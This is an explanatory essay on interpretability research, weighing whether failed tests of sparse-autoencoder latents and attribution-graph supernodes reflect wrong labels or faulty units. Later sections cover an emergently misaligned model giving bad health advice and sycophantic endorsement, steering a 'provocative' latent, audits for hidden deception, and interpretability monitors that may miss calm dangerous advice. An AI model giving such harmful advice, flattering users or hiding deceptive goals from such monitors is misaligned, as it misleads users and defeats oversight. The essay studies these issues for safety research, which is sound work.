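|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automatic, all latents | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

The pipeline's large lead on the first test is weak evidence that it groups latents better. The pipeline sorts latents by their descriptions, and the judge then matches descriptions of the same kind, while a human annotator may group latents that have different descriptions but play the same role. On passages, the pipeline's groups and the human groups scored about the same, and the human groups scored slightly higher with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge. Neither test measures whether the pipeline and the annotators put the same latents together.

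A harder test used 100 prompts such as "The capital of the state containing Dallas is", where the model should first identify the state. The pipeline produced a supernode for the intermediate state or country on 97 of them. GPT-5 mini had the prompt when it named the supernodes, so it could have inferred a suitable name from the prompt alone. But switching these supernodes off lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling their activity raised it, so the latents did affect the answer.

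On about 200 addition problems, the pipeline produced 1,885 supernodes, and only 12 had names that described a step of arithmetic. Most named a symbol in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign. In a sample of 20 of these graphs, the judge still found the right latent 87% of the time. The names could therefore score well without explaining the calculation. Patel and colleagues blame coarse labels, which is plausible because the naming prompt asks for at most five everyday words. However, they took the expected structure from work on other models. Plots of each latent's activity over many sums, like those for Claude 3.5 Haiku, would show whether Gemma's latents have this structure and the labels fail to describe it.

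Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group units by what they do on the prompts under study, and their units are neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. For each neuron with activity $m$, they estimate how much each input token $x_i$ contributes to that activity, and how much the neuron contributes to the score $y_j$ of each possible next token:

$$\text{input}_i = x_i \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \text{output}_j = m\,\frac{\partial y_j}{\partial m}$$

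The similarity between two neurons is the harmonic mean of two cosine similarities, one for their input lists and one for their output lists, with negative values set to zero. If the similarity is 0.9 for inputs and 0.1 for outputs, the harmonic mean is 0.18, whereas the ordinary mean would be 0.5. Neurons that respond to the same words but push towards different answers therefore tend to end up in different supernodes.

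Arora and colleagues had an expert and a language model describe the same eight handmade supernodes for the Dallas prompt. They scored the descriptions by using them to simulate the input and output values. For inputs, the average correlation was 0.779 with the expert's descriptions and 0.774 with the model's. For outputs, it was 0.648 and 0.812. On the "state" supernode, the output score rose from 0.477 with the expert's description to 0.810 with the model's, so the low score came from the expert's description rather than the supernode. However, the overall comparison is biased towards the language model because Arora and colleagues kept the best of its 20 attempts.

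They then studied a prompt that gets Llama to recommend taking five leftover pills at once. They set each supernode's activity to zero or doubled it and measured how often 50 replies gave harmful advice. Without any change, 28% did:

| Automatic name | Set to zero | Doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| Urgent medication reminders | 0% | 52% |
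| Medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

Removing the supernode "pills safety redirect" made harmful advice much more common, as its name suggests. But removing "medication safety deflection" eliminated the harmful advice, and removing "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled it, the opposite of what their names suggest. These names may correctly describe the effect on the next token, which is all the output descriptions cover, but not the effect on a whole reply. Or these supernodes may combine neurons with different effects. Changing the neurons one at a time would help distinguish these explanations.

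### Testing names by swapping answers

In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) test each latent in a graph before naming it. They run it on four or five new prompts about the same concepts, such as "A major city in Texas, USA is Dallas". One latent peaks on "is" in the original prompt, which suggests it is a latent for that word. In the new prompts it peaks on "is", "the" or "as" just before the word "capital", so they name it "Say (capital)". They use fixed rules to sort the latents into four roles, and group latents with the same role and name into a supernode.

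They test the names by trying to change the answer. To turn Indiana's capital into Minnesota's, they suppress the latents named for Indiana and amplify those named for Minnesota. For comparison, they amplify and suppress random latents from the same layers, or the most influential latents regardless of name. These are the shares of swaps that produced the intended answer in Gemma 2 2B:

| Question | Named latents | Random latents | Most influential latents |
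|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a city's state | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Author of a character's book | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founder of a product's company | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First name of a painting's artist | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The figures for named latents count a swap as successful if any of seven combinations of supernodes worked, with the strength adjusted if necessary. For capitals, the best single combination at the standard strength worked 43.6% of the time. The controls also had their strength adjusted, so the adjustment does not explain the gap.

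The Dallas graph also had a published human annotation. Swaps based on it changed the answer to Austin for 38 of the other 49 states, compared with 40 for swaps based on the automatic supernodes. The human-annotated swaps amplified four latents each on average, and the automatic ones about 97. When Birardi and Paulo kept the 22 latents from the human annotation but shuffled their names, none of the 49 swaps worked. The names determine which latents a swap amplifies, so they must have carried useful information beyond the choice of the 22. The shuffled swaps also amplified latents with less influence in the graph, but that alone is unlikely to explain the failure, because amplifying large sets of highly influential latents worked for at most six states.

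Birardi and Paulo's failed swaps had different causes. An attempt to change the model's answer from Ohio's capital to Oklahoma's produced a fragment of computer code at the standard strength but worked at a quarter of that strength, so the test was at fault. Another swap used latents grouped under a company name and should have changed the answer from Microsoft's founder to Oculus's. The model instead wrote "Rift", an Oculus product, so the label probably named the wrong concept. Amplifying the latents for Kansas once produced Hutchinson, a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka. The label "Kansas" is accurate for latents that represent the state's cities, but too broad to predict that they would produce the capital. For the questions about products and paintings, Birardi and Paulo could not tell whether their grouping, the graphs or the transcoder caused the low success rates.

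### Changing the units on the same task

Another way to test whether the label or the unit is wrong is to build the graph from different units while keeping the same prompt and annotation method. In the 18-layer model, Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer. On one prompt, 61% of the influence from the input to the output passed through latents rather than error nodes with the cross-layer transcoder, compared with 37% with the per-layer transcoders. Both did clearly better than neurons on automated interpretability scores.

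The cross-layer graphs also have shorter paths, averaging 2.3 steps compared with 3.7 for the per-layer graphs, but a shorter path can omit part of the real computation. In the per-layer graph for "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a chain of Copenhagen latents activates a Denmark latent, and the two concepts then reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph merges the repeated Copenhagen latents and leaves out this mutual reinforcement. If the original model works this way, the cross-layer graph connects its units incorrectly even though their labels are good.

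Patel and colleagues ran their annotation method on both neurons and per-layer transcoder latents for the 100 questions about capitals. The method placed 60.2% of the latents in supernodes but only 21.6% of the neurons. On the question about the capital of the state containing Burlington, the transcoder graph had a "Vermont" supernode and the neuron graph did not. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't correspond to a clean concept.

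Graph size also explains part of the gap. The neuron graphs had about 148 units each and the transcoder graphs about 45, so the neuron graphs probably included more units of little importance. When Patel and colleagues gave the pipeline more latents on the 15 human-annotated graphs, the grouped share fell from about 54% of the top 50 latents to 45% of the top 150. The 45% is still twice the figure for neurons, although the prompts differ.

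The annotation method may also work poorly for neurons, because it needs a good description of each unit alone and a polysemantic neuron is hard to describe that way. Arora and colleagues grouped neurons by their effects and did find a "Dallas Texas" supernode in Llama. Setting it to zero cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, so a neuron without a clear label can still be a useful part of a circuit. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that active neurons preserved a model's predictions better than a transcoder did, which is another reason not to dismiss neurons because they are hard to name. Arora and colleagues also cite their earlier finding that circuits made of neurons are about as sparse as those made of SAE latents.

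### When several circuits fit

All these tests assume there is one right circuit to find. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption in networks small enough to examine exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. They then tried every possible circuit by removing all the neurons and connections outside it, and found 85 that still gave the right answer every time.

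This is an ambiguity about units, since different sets of neurons and connections reproduce the same behaviour. For each circuit, they also looked for logic gates that could serve as labels for its neurons. A label counts as consistent if some cut-off turns the neuron's activity into the output of that gate. Suppose a neuron has these values:

| Inputs | Activity | Cut-off at 0.2 | Cut-off at 0.6 |
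|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron computes OR with the lower cut-off and AND with the higher one. Both labels fit the same unit, and both can remain valid if the later neurons also have consistent labels. The 85 circuits had an average of 535.8 complete interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

Interventions did not remove the ambiguity. Méloux and colleagues also started from two possible algorithms for XOR and looked for neurons that matched the algorithms' intermediate steps. They counted a match only if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect on the output as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

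The number of interpretations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median across the trained networks was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and about 910,000 with five. No network had exactly one interpretation. The counts leave out some interpretations, because Méloux and colleagues skipped the larger circuits in this experiment. But they may also be too high as a measure of disagreement, because two circuits count separately even if they differ only by a connection that doesn't affect the answer. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

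Toy networks may not be representative of language models. A network with spare neurons and only one task can do that task in more ways than a network that must also do many others. The experiments partly support this concern, because training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, though the decline was no longer statistically significant beyond four gates.

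Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones and found 3,209 working circuits in its last layers. Those layers have only three neurons each, so the search still covered a tiny network, though its inputs came from a larger one. The result shows that ambiguity can persist with more complex data, but it gives no estimate of the ambiguity in a language model.

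### Attention heads with several jobs

Attention heads are larger units than neurons or latents, and Ameisen and colleagues avoid using them as nodes because one head can have many unrelated roles. A head determines which earlier tokens it reads from and what information it moves from them. Ablation, which switches the head off, removes both functions. If the model then fails, the head mattered on that prompt, but several labels for the head could fit that result.

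A model should continue the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". *Induction heads* help with this by finding an earlier occurrence of the current word and copying whatever followed it. A researcher who saw only this example could label such a head "copies people's names", and ablating the head would seem to confirm that label. A text that repeats "printer 7B" would distinguish that label from "induction head", because an induction head should also help the model write "7B" after the next "printer".

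Even the better of two labels for an attention head may describe only part of what the head does. Suppose a head copies repeated words in stories and matches brackets in computer code. Ablating it on stories would support the copying label, and ablating it on code would support the bracket-matching label, but ablating it on a mixture would give a single drop in accuracy that doesn't identify either job. To separate the jobs, a researcher has to test the head on different kinds of text and change which tokens it attends to independently of what information it moves from them.

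The attribution graph treats the attention patterns as given, so it does not solve this problem. For the "Aunt Sally" text, it connects the earlier "Sally" to the output without explaining why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, it traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options but leaves out how the model identified 1945 as correct. Further work found three latents that fire on correct options, and interventions confirmed that they matter, but how attention uses them is still a guess.

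A head can also be too small a unit. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that some behaviour is spread over several heads, each with its own attention pattern. Ablating one of them may change very little because the others still produce the behaviour, so a researcher could conclude that a correct label was false.

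## What the confusion does to claims about models

Several research groups have reported SAE latents that track a language model's reasoning. They look for latents that are much more active on step-by-step reasoning than on ordinary text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested whether latents found this way actually track reasoning. From each of 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset, they took the 100 latents with the largest contrast, measured by Cohen's $d$ (the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation).

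They first inserted a few of each latent's most activating tokens into unrelated web text. Depending on the combination, this made 45% to 90% of the candidates more active. These figures count effects as small as $d = 0.2$ and use whichever way of inserting tokens worked best for each latent. If activity followed a bell curve, $d = 0.2$ would mean that a text with inserted tokens activates the latent more strongly than an untouched one only 56% of the time. In the 14 combinations that the main text covers, 23% to 66% of the candidates showed a large effect ($d \geq 0.8$). The average contrast between reasoning and web text in these combinations was 0.675 to 1.043, so for many latents a few tokens had about as much effect as real reasoning has on a typical candidate.

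Gemini 3 Pro then searched for counterexamples to the label "reasoning" for 248 of the remaining latents. It guessed which pattern each latent detects, wrote texts that contain the pattern but no reasoning, and paraphrased the reasoning passages that activate the latent most. A new text counted against the label if it reached at least half of the latent's highest activation on the reasoning passages, and a paraphrase counted if it stayed below 5% of that activation. Gemini found both kinds of counterexample for every latent, and none passed as a reasoning latent. Many of the latents responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or "We are given".

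Either the label or the dictionary could be at fault. A latent that fires on "Let's break down" in any text is a good unit with the wrong label. It is less clear which is at fault for the 248, because Gemini could stop after three counterexamples of each kind. The test therefore shows that exceptions exist but not how common they are. Latent 6510 would fail a similar test as a detector of words that start with S, because it doesn't fire on "short".

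The experiment provides little evidence about whether the dictionaries lack a reasoning latent. Step-by-step solutions also differ from web text in style, so a latent for reasoning itself might not be among the 100 with the largest contrast. A probe could help settle this if the cue phrases were equally common in its examples with and without reasoning. If it still worked on the paraphrases that don't activate the latents, the model would represent reasoning in a form that none of the candidates captures. Ma and colleagues leave open the possibility that reasoning is spread over many latents, mixed with cues in a single latent, or stored in a non-linear form.

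### Why sparse training might favour simple cues

Ma and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect latents for cues. They model the activation on a reasoning passage as

$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g$$

Here $v_1$ is the direction of a cue that recurs in reasoning, such as the word "wait". The random vector $g$ represents everything that varies between passages, such as phrasing and the division into steps, and is spread evenly over $k-1$ other directions. Ma and colleagues assume that all these directions are perpendicular and that a perfect dictionary has one latent for each, so that any loss must come from the sparsity penalty $\lambda$.

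In this setting, the penalty reduces the size of each latent's activity by $\lambda/2$ and silences any latent that would have been weaker than that. The cue pays this cost once. The varying part pays it in every direction, and its typical size in each is only $b/\sqrt{k-1}$. On average, the share of its squared length that survives is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

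With $a = b = 1$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the cue's latent fires at 0.75. If the varying part covers 100 directions, its typical size in each is 0.1, well below the cut-off of 0.25. At most 1.4% of the varying part's squared length survives, compared with about 42% if it covered only four directions.

The theorem explains how an SAE can capture the cue and miss the rest of the reasoning. If reasoning works this way, both faults occur together: the label "reasoning" is wrong for the cue's latent, and the latents for the rest fail to fire. But the theorem assumes that the cue is the only thing reasoning passages have in common. If the network also had a fixed direction for "checking an earlier step", the SAE would capture that direction as easily as the cue. It would also capture more of the varying part if each passage used a few directions strongly, which is what SAEs assume about activations.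 The theorem therefore can't show that Gemma lacks a reasoning direction, and Ma and colleagues present it only as motivation for their tests.

### What a failed prediction refutes

Philosophers of science have long studied the general form of this problem. Let $U$ be the claim that the unit is sound, $L$ the claim that the label is right, and $T$ the assumption that the test works. None of them alone predicts that a latent will fire on a paraphrase. The argument runs:

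1. If $U$, $L$ and $T$ are all true, the latent fires on the paraphrase.
2. The latent does not fire.
3. Therefore at least one of $U$, $L$ and $T$ is false.

Logic alone can't identify which assumption made a prediction fail. The French physicist Pierre Duhem made this point about physics in the early twentieth century, writing that a failed prediction reveals an error somewhere among the assumptions, but "where this error lies is just what it does not tell us". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* explains how W. V. O. Quine later extended the argument to all knowledge, holding that people can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, if they change enough of their other beliefs. Someone who wants to keep the label "reasoning" can say that Gemini's paraphrases removed the reasoning, or that its other texts contained some reasoning.

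When a prediction fails, no simple rule determines which assumption is wrong, as two cases from astronomy show. When Uranus did not follow the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and questioned the assumption that there were only seven planets, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. They tried the same approach when Mercury's orbit disagreed with the theory, and proposed a planet called Vulcan. Vulcan does not exist, and Einstein's theory of general relativity later explained the orbit. Similarly, revising the label worked for the latent that turned out to detect Dart code, but it may not be the right response to the next failure.

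The philosopher Larry Laudan objected that conclusions drawn from Quine's argument are often too strong, because being able to keep a belief doesn't make it reasonable to do so. The encyclopedia replies that, for Quine, the principles of good reasoning are themselves open to revision, so Laudan can't take them for granted. This reply matters for a theory of all knowledge, but it makes little difference to a dispute about a latent, where both sides accept the same statistics. If people who don't know the latent's activity agree that the paraphrases still contain the reasoning, it is no longer reasonable to blame the paraphrases.

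Physicists deal with Duhem's problem in much the same way. *Model Choice and Crucial Tests* (2018), a study of the Higgs boson's discovery, describes how they compare rival theories under the same background assumptions and test those assumptions separately under many conditions. They ran some of these tests before the collider was built. Comparing the theories corresponds to scoring two labels on the same latent with the same test, and testing the assumptions corresponds to trying a scorer on latents whose correct labels are known.

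Probability can express how such checks shift the blame. Suppose a researcher believes that the unit has a 70% chance of being sound, the label a 60% chance of being right, and the test a 90% chance of working. Suppose also that these are independent and that the prediction succeeds only if all three hold. The prediction then fails with probability $1 - 0.7 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.622$. After a failure, the chance that each is at fault is:

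| Part | Before checking the test | After checks raise trust in it to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Label | 64% | 68% |
| Unit | 48% | 51% |
| Test | 16% | 2% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because several parts can be wrong at once. Checking the test nearly rules it out as the source of the failure, but hardly helps to choose between the label and the unit. The label is still the most likely to be wrong only because the researcher trusted it least to begin with. *The bayesian treatment of auxiliary hypotheses* (2001) argues that the standard Bayesian solution begs the question against people who think the problem has no solution, and proposes an alternative. Experiments with known answers can supply some of the starting probabilities, though results from letters and artificial data may be a poor guide to a latent for reasoning.

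Duhem also raised a different problem. When a prediction succeeds, another theory may fit the same evidence equally well. Philosophers call this *contrastive underdetermination*, and Méloux and colleagues connect it to the many circuits that can explain one behaviour.

### Four kinds of failure

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because the researchers had not corrected for testing many regions at once. The paper distinguishes four ways in which an interpretation can fail, and faults in labels and units can each take any of the four forms:

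| Failure | Example with the label | Example with the unit |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation error: the result depends on the sample or the random seed | The explainer happens to see passages from only one context | The latent appears in one training run but not in the next |
| Misspecification: even the best permitted explanation fits badly | The prompt allows five words, and the pattern needs fifteen | No latent in the dictionary covers all words starting with S |
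| Non-identifiability: incompatible explanations fit equally well | "Truth" and "prescribed answer" fit the same probe | Different circuits give the same answers |
| Mismatch: the measurement is not about what the claim is about | A label based on inputs supports a claim about outputs | A direction that a probe can read supports a claim about what the model uses |

*Dead Salmons* regards non-identifiability as the deepest problem and traces it to two sources. *Underspecification* means that the data are not enough to decide between explanations. It mainly affects probes and SAEs, and the remedy is to permit fewer explanations. *Overdetermination* means that the network has several mechanisms that can each produce the same behaviour on their own. It mainly affects experiments that switch off parts of the network, and the remedy is to try more kinds of intervention.

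The paper also defines how badly an explanation fits. A researcher chooses a set of questions about the model, a set of permitted explanations, and a measure of error. The average error of the best permitted explanation is the *residual risk*, which measures misspecification. If an explanation consists of a unit $u$ and a label $\ell$, with average error $R(u, \ell)$, we can use this definition to divide the error between them:

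$$R(u,\ell) = \big[R(u,\ell) - \min_{\ell'} R(u,\ell')\big] + \big[\min_{\ell'} R(u,\ell') - \min_{u',\ell'} R(u',\ell')\big] + \min_{u',\ell'} R(u',\ell')$$

The first bracket is the error that a better label for the same unit would remove. The second is the error that a better unit would remove, and the last term is the residual risk. Suppose a researcher predicts whether the model will treat a word as starting with S. The predictions are wrong 30% of the time with the current label, 12% with the best label for that latent, and 5% with the best latent in any dictionary. The label then accounts for 18 percentage points of the error and the unit for 7.

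This division makes sense only if the questions are about the model. If they were about the latent's own activity, the best unit would be the one that is easiest to predict, such as a latent that fires on "the". The lowest possible error over all labels is also unknown, because a search finds only the best label it tried. If an untried label for this latent would have been wrong only 6% of the time, 6 of the 7 points blamed on the unit should be blamed on the label. Allowing labels with exceptions can also shift blame from the unit to the label.

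### "The model represents X"

The usual evidence that a model represents X is a latent labeled X with a good score. If the label is wrong, the model usually represents something else, such as the phrase "Let's break down" instead of reasoning. The original claim is then unsupported, but a narrower one may replace it.

How much a faulty unit weakens a claim about a model depends on the fault. If a latent detects most S-words but misses "short", it is still enough evidence that Gemma represents initial letters. But if the latent is an artefact of the SAE's training, changing its label won't save the claim. A good label doesn't rule this out, since SAEs trained on random networks also have latents with good labels.

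*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out which claims common kinds of evidence support. A good label score shows only that the label predicts when the latent fires. Similarly, if activations at some layer predict whether a model will refuse a request, refusal can be decoded from that layer, but something else in an earlier layer may cause both the activations and the refusal.

Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims in 50 papers to see how often claims went beyond the evidence. About half could be read as stronger than the method supported. That count depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers may use to mean only that a probe can read the property. It is therefore a better measure of unclear wording than of false claims.

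### "The model does not represent X"

One good latent can support a claim of presence, whereas a claim of absence depends on the whole dictionary and all its labels. Suppose an auditor searches the labels for "deception" and finds nothing. The model may have no such representation, but there are other explanations:

- The latent exists under another name, like the one that identified Italian items under the label "names of researchers and scientific authors".
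- The dictionary has no single latent for deception, because training split it or never found it.
- The latent exists but has a gap in the cases that the auditor tested.
- The auditor used the wrong kind of text.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a "refusal" feature that researchers found in a model's activations on chat text. The feature did not carry over when the same model read web text, so someone who had studied only web text could have wrongly concluded that the model has no representation of refusal.

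A rough calculation shows how weak an empty search can be. Suppose that when a model represents a concept, the dictionary has a latent for it 70% of the time, and the label of that latent mentions the concept 80% of the time. The search then succeeds in 56% of the cases where it should. If the auditor thought beforehand that the model was as likely as not to represent deception, an empty search lowers that probability only to

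$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.44}{0.5 \times 0.44 + 0.5} \approx 31\%$$

This assumes that the search never finds a deception latent in a model that doesn't represent deception. False hits would instead be a problem for claims that a model represents deception.

The auditor can improve on this by running the same search on a model that does represent the concept, such as one trained to lie in Jayabahu's game. If the search finds deception there, its failure in another model is stronger evidence that the concept is absent. Probes trained directly on marked examples also avoid the dictionary's gaps, though a failed probe doesn't prove absence either. It is safer to make a narrower claim. The work of Ma and colleagues supports the claim that none of these 248 latents tracks reasoning reliably, but not the claim that Gemma has no representation of reasoning.

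Safety arguments are especially likely to need claims that something is absent from a model, because they often depend on the model having no hidden goal or plan to deceive. *Understanding AI from the Inside* warns that safety guarantees based on an incomplete understanding of a model may fail unexpectedly.

### "The model uses X to do Y"

A claim that a model uses a concept X needs evidence from an intervention. If amplifying a latent changes the model's behaviour, the latent's direction affects that behaviour, whatever its label. The label matters only for the part of the claim that says the direction represents X.

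Ma and colleagues describe how a wrong label can lead researchers to explain a real effect incorrectly. Suppose a latent detects the word "wait", and amplifying it makes the model write "wait" more often. The model may then check its work, as it tends to do after that word anyway. A researcher could conclude that the latent represents reflection, when it only promotes a word that triggers reflection elsewhere in the model.

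In their own experiment, they amplified three candidate latents in Gemma 3 12B and measured its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%, respectively. They describe the results as minimal changes or degradations, but the drop to 13.6% is large. That score is also below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so amplifying the first latent probably disrupted the model's answers in general. The drop is therefore poor evidence about whether the model uses that latent to reason.

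The choice of label can even affect whether we call a model biased. Lee and colleagues imagine a system that translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish and chooses the masculine "El doctor" because of one neuron. In the system's toy training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors, so "doctor" and "male" fit the neuron equally well. If the neuron detects doctors, the system is inferring gender from a profession, but if it detects male people, the system is doing what Spanish grammar requires. Switching the neuron off would remove the masculine form in either case, so it wouldn't show which label is right. Sentences about a male nurse and a female doctor would.

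A faulty unit can also make the claim wrong. If a direction mixes politeness with agreement, amplifying it may make a model more agreeable, and a researcher who labelled the direction "politeness" would attribute to politeness an effect of the agreement component. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat a direction that steers behaviour as a *control handle*. Researchers would need further evidence to show that it is also a variable the model uses, such as the same effect in new settings and little effect on unrelated behaviour.

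Like other claims of absence, the claim that a model does *not* use X is hard to establish, because another pathway may take over when researchers switch off a latent. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists such compensation as a case of overdetermination.

### A safety analysis built on one latent

*Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) shows how these questions arise in practice. The two OpenAI researchers studied a model trained to give inaccurate health information, which also made it behave badly on unrelated subjects. They collected 35 pairs of good and bad replies to the same prompts and looked for the latents that had contributed most to the bad ones.

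To estimate a latent's contribution, they ask how much harder the reply would be to predict if the latent's direction $d$ had its average value. Let $a_t$ be the activation vector at token $t$ of the prompt, $\bar{a}$ the average activation over many prompts, and $g_t$ the gradient of the model's loss on the reply. The estimate is

$$\delta_t = -(g_t \cdot d)\,\big((a_t - \bar{a}) \cdot d\big)$$

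If $g_t \cdot d = -0.2$ and the activation is 3 units above average along $d$, then $\delta_t = 0.6$. Setting the activation along $d$ to its average would raise the loss by about 0.6. If the loss covers the whole reply, the reply's probability would fall to about 55% of its former value. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average $\delta_t$ over the prompt and subtract the same average for the good reply.

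They then steered with each of the top 100 latents, suppressing it in the misaligned model or amplifying it in a well-behaved one, and had GPT-5 grade the replies. Many changed the amount of bad behaviour more than random latents typically did. In a second study, they used 148 pairs of replies from a model that sometimes endorsed users' beliefs when it should not have. The same latent came first in both studies. Amplifying it increased misaligned behaviour by 53% and undesirable endorsement by 40%, more than any other latent they tested.

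They named it the "provocative" feature based on three sources of evidence. The words closest to its direction include "outrage", "screaming" and "evil", but also "embrace". GPT-5 described the passages that activate it most as long political arguments, including emotional public commentary. It described the text the model writes under steering as provocative and aggressive, often with violent rhetoric.

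The label fits the steered text better than it fits the activating passages. A latent for political argument could also fire on calm essays about policy, whereas a latent for provocation should fire on insults about football. Testing the latent on both kinds of text would help choose between the labels. The difference in fit may also come from the unit, because the contribution formula and the steering use only the decoder's direction, whereas the activating passages depend on the encoder.

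The causal result doesn't depend on any of this. Dupre la Tour and Mossing selected the latent by its estimated effect on the replies and checked it by steering, so the direction would still promote both behaviours if they had named it "politics" or given it no name. Their broader conclusion, that a single feature associated with provocative content can steer the model towards both problems, depends on both the label and the unit. The label has to be right about the provocative content, and the latent has to be one unit, although it could combine two directions that each affect one behaviour. Finding the same latent in an SAE trained with another seed would support the claim that it is one unit.

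### When a unit only has to be useful

Some researchers reply that it doesn't matter whether a latent is a real unit, as long as it predicts bad behaviour or helps to prevent it. Bas van Fraassen defended a similar view of science, *constructive empiricism*, under which a theory has to be right only about what people can observe. *Dead Salmons* takes a pragmatic position of this kind. It argues that a network has no single correct explanation, but that there is an objective answer to which explanation does best once a researcher has fixed the questions, the permitted explanations and the measure of error.

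Realists want more than this. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists could not see and had to propose before discovering. They call an explanation *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations layer by layer. Behavioural faithfulness can satisfy a pragmatist, but explanatory faithfulness is required to support a claim about what a model represents.

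How accurate a unit has to be depends on its purpose. According to Joshi and colleagues, a yes-or-no classifier can work with any linear mixture of the underlying variables, because a linear classifier can still separate the two groups after the variables are mixed. Steering may need only the right group of directions. Editing a single fact requires the individual variables. A latent that mixes two concepts could therefore be good enough for a monitor but useless for editing a single fact.

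Pragmatism is risky when conditions change. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a test task is informative only if it rules out other explanations that would pass the same test and fail later. They cite probes built on SAE latents, whose performance dropped on new kinds of data. *Dead Salmons* adds that a measure of usefulness can mislead without a comparison to chance or an estimate of uncertainty. A pragmatist also can't claim that something is absent from a model, because the usefulness of some units is not evidence about what the others missed.

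The label still matters to a pragmatist because it affects where people expect a unit to work. Suppose a company uses the "provocative" latent as an alarm for misaligned replies, and the alarm works well in tests. If the company calls it a "misalignment" latent, it will expect the alarm to catch a model that calmly gives dangerous medical advice. But if the latent tracks provocative language, the alarm may not go off. With the label "provocative", the company would have known to test that case first.
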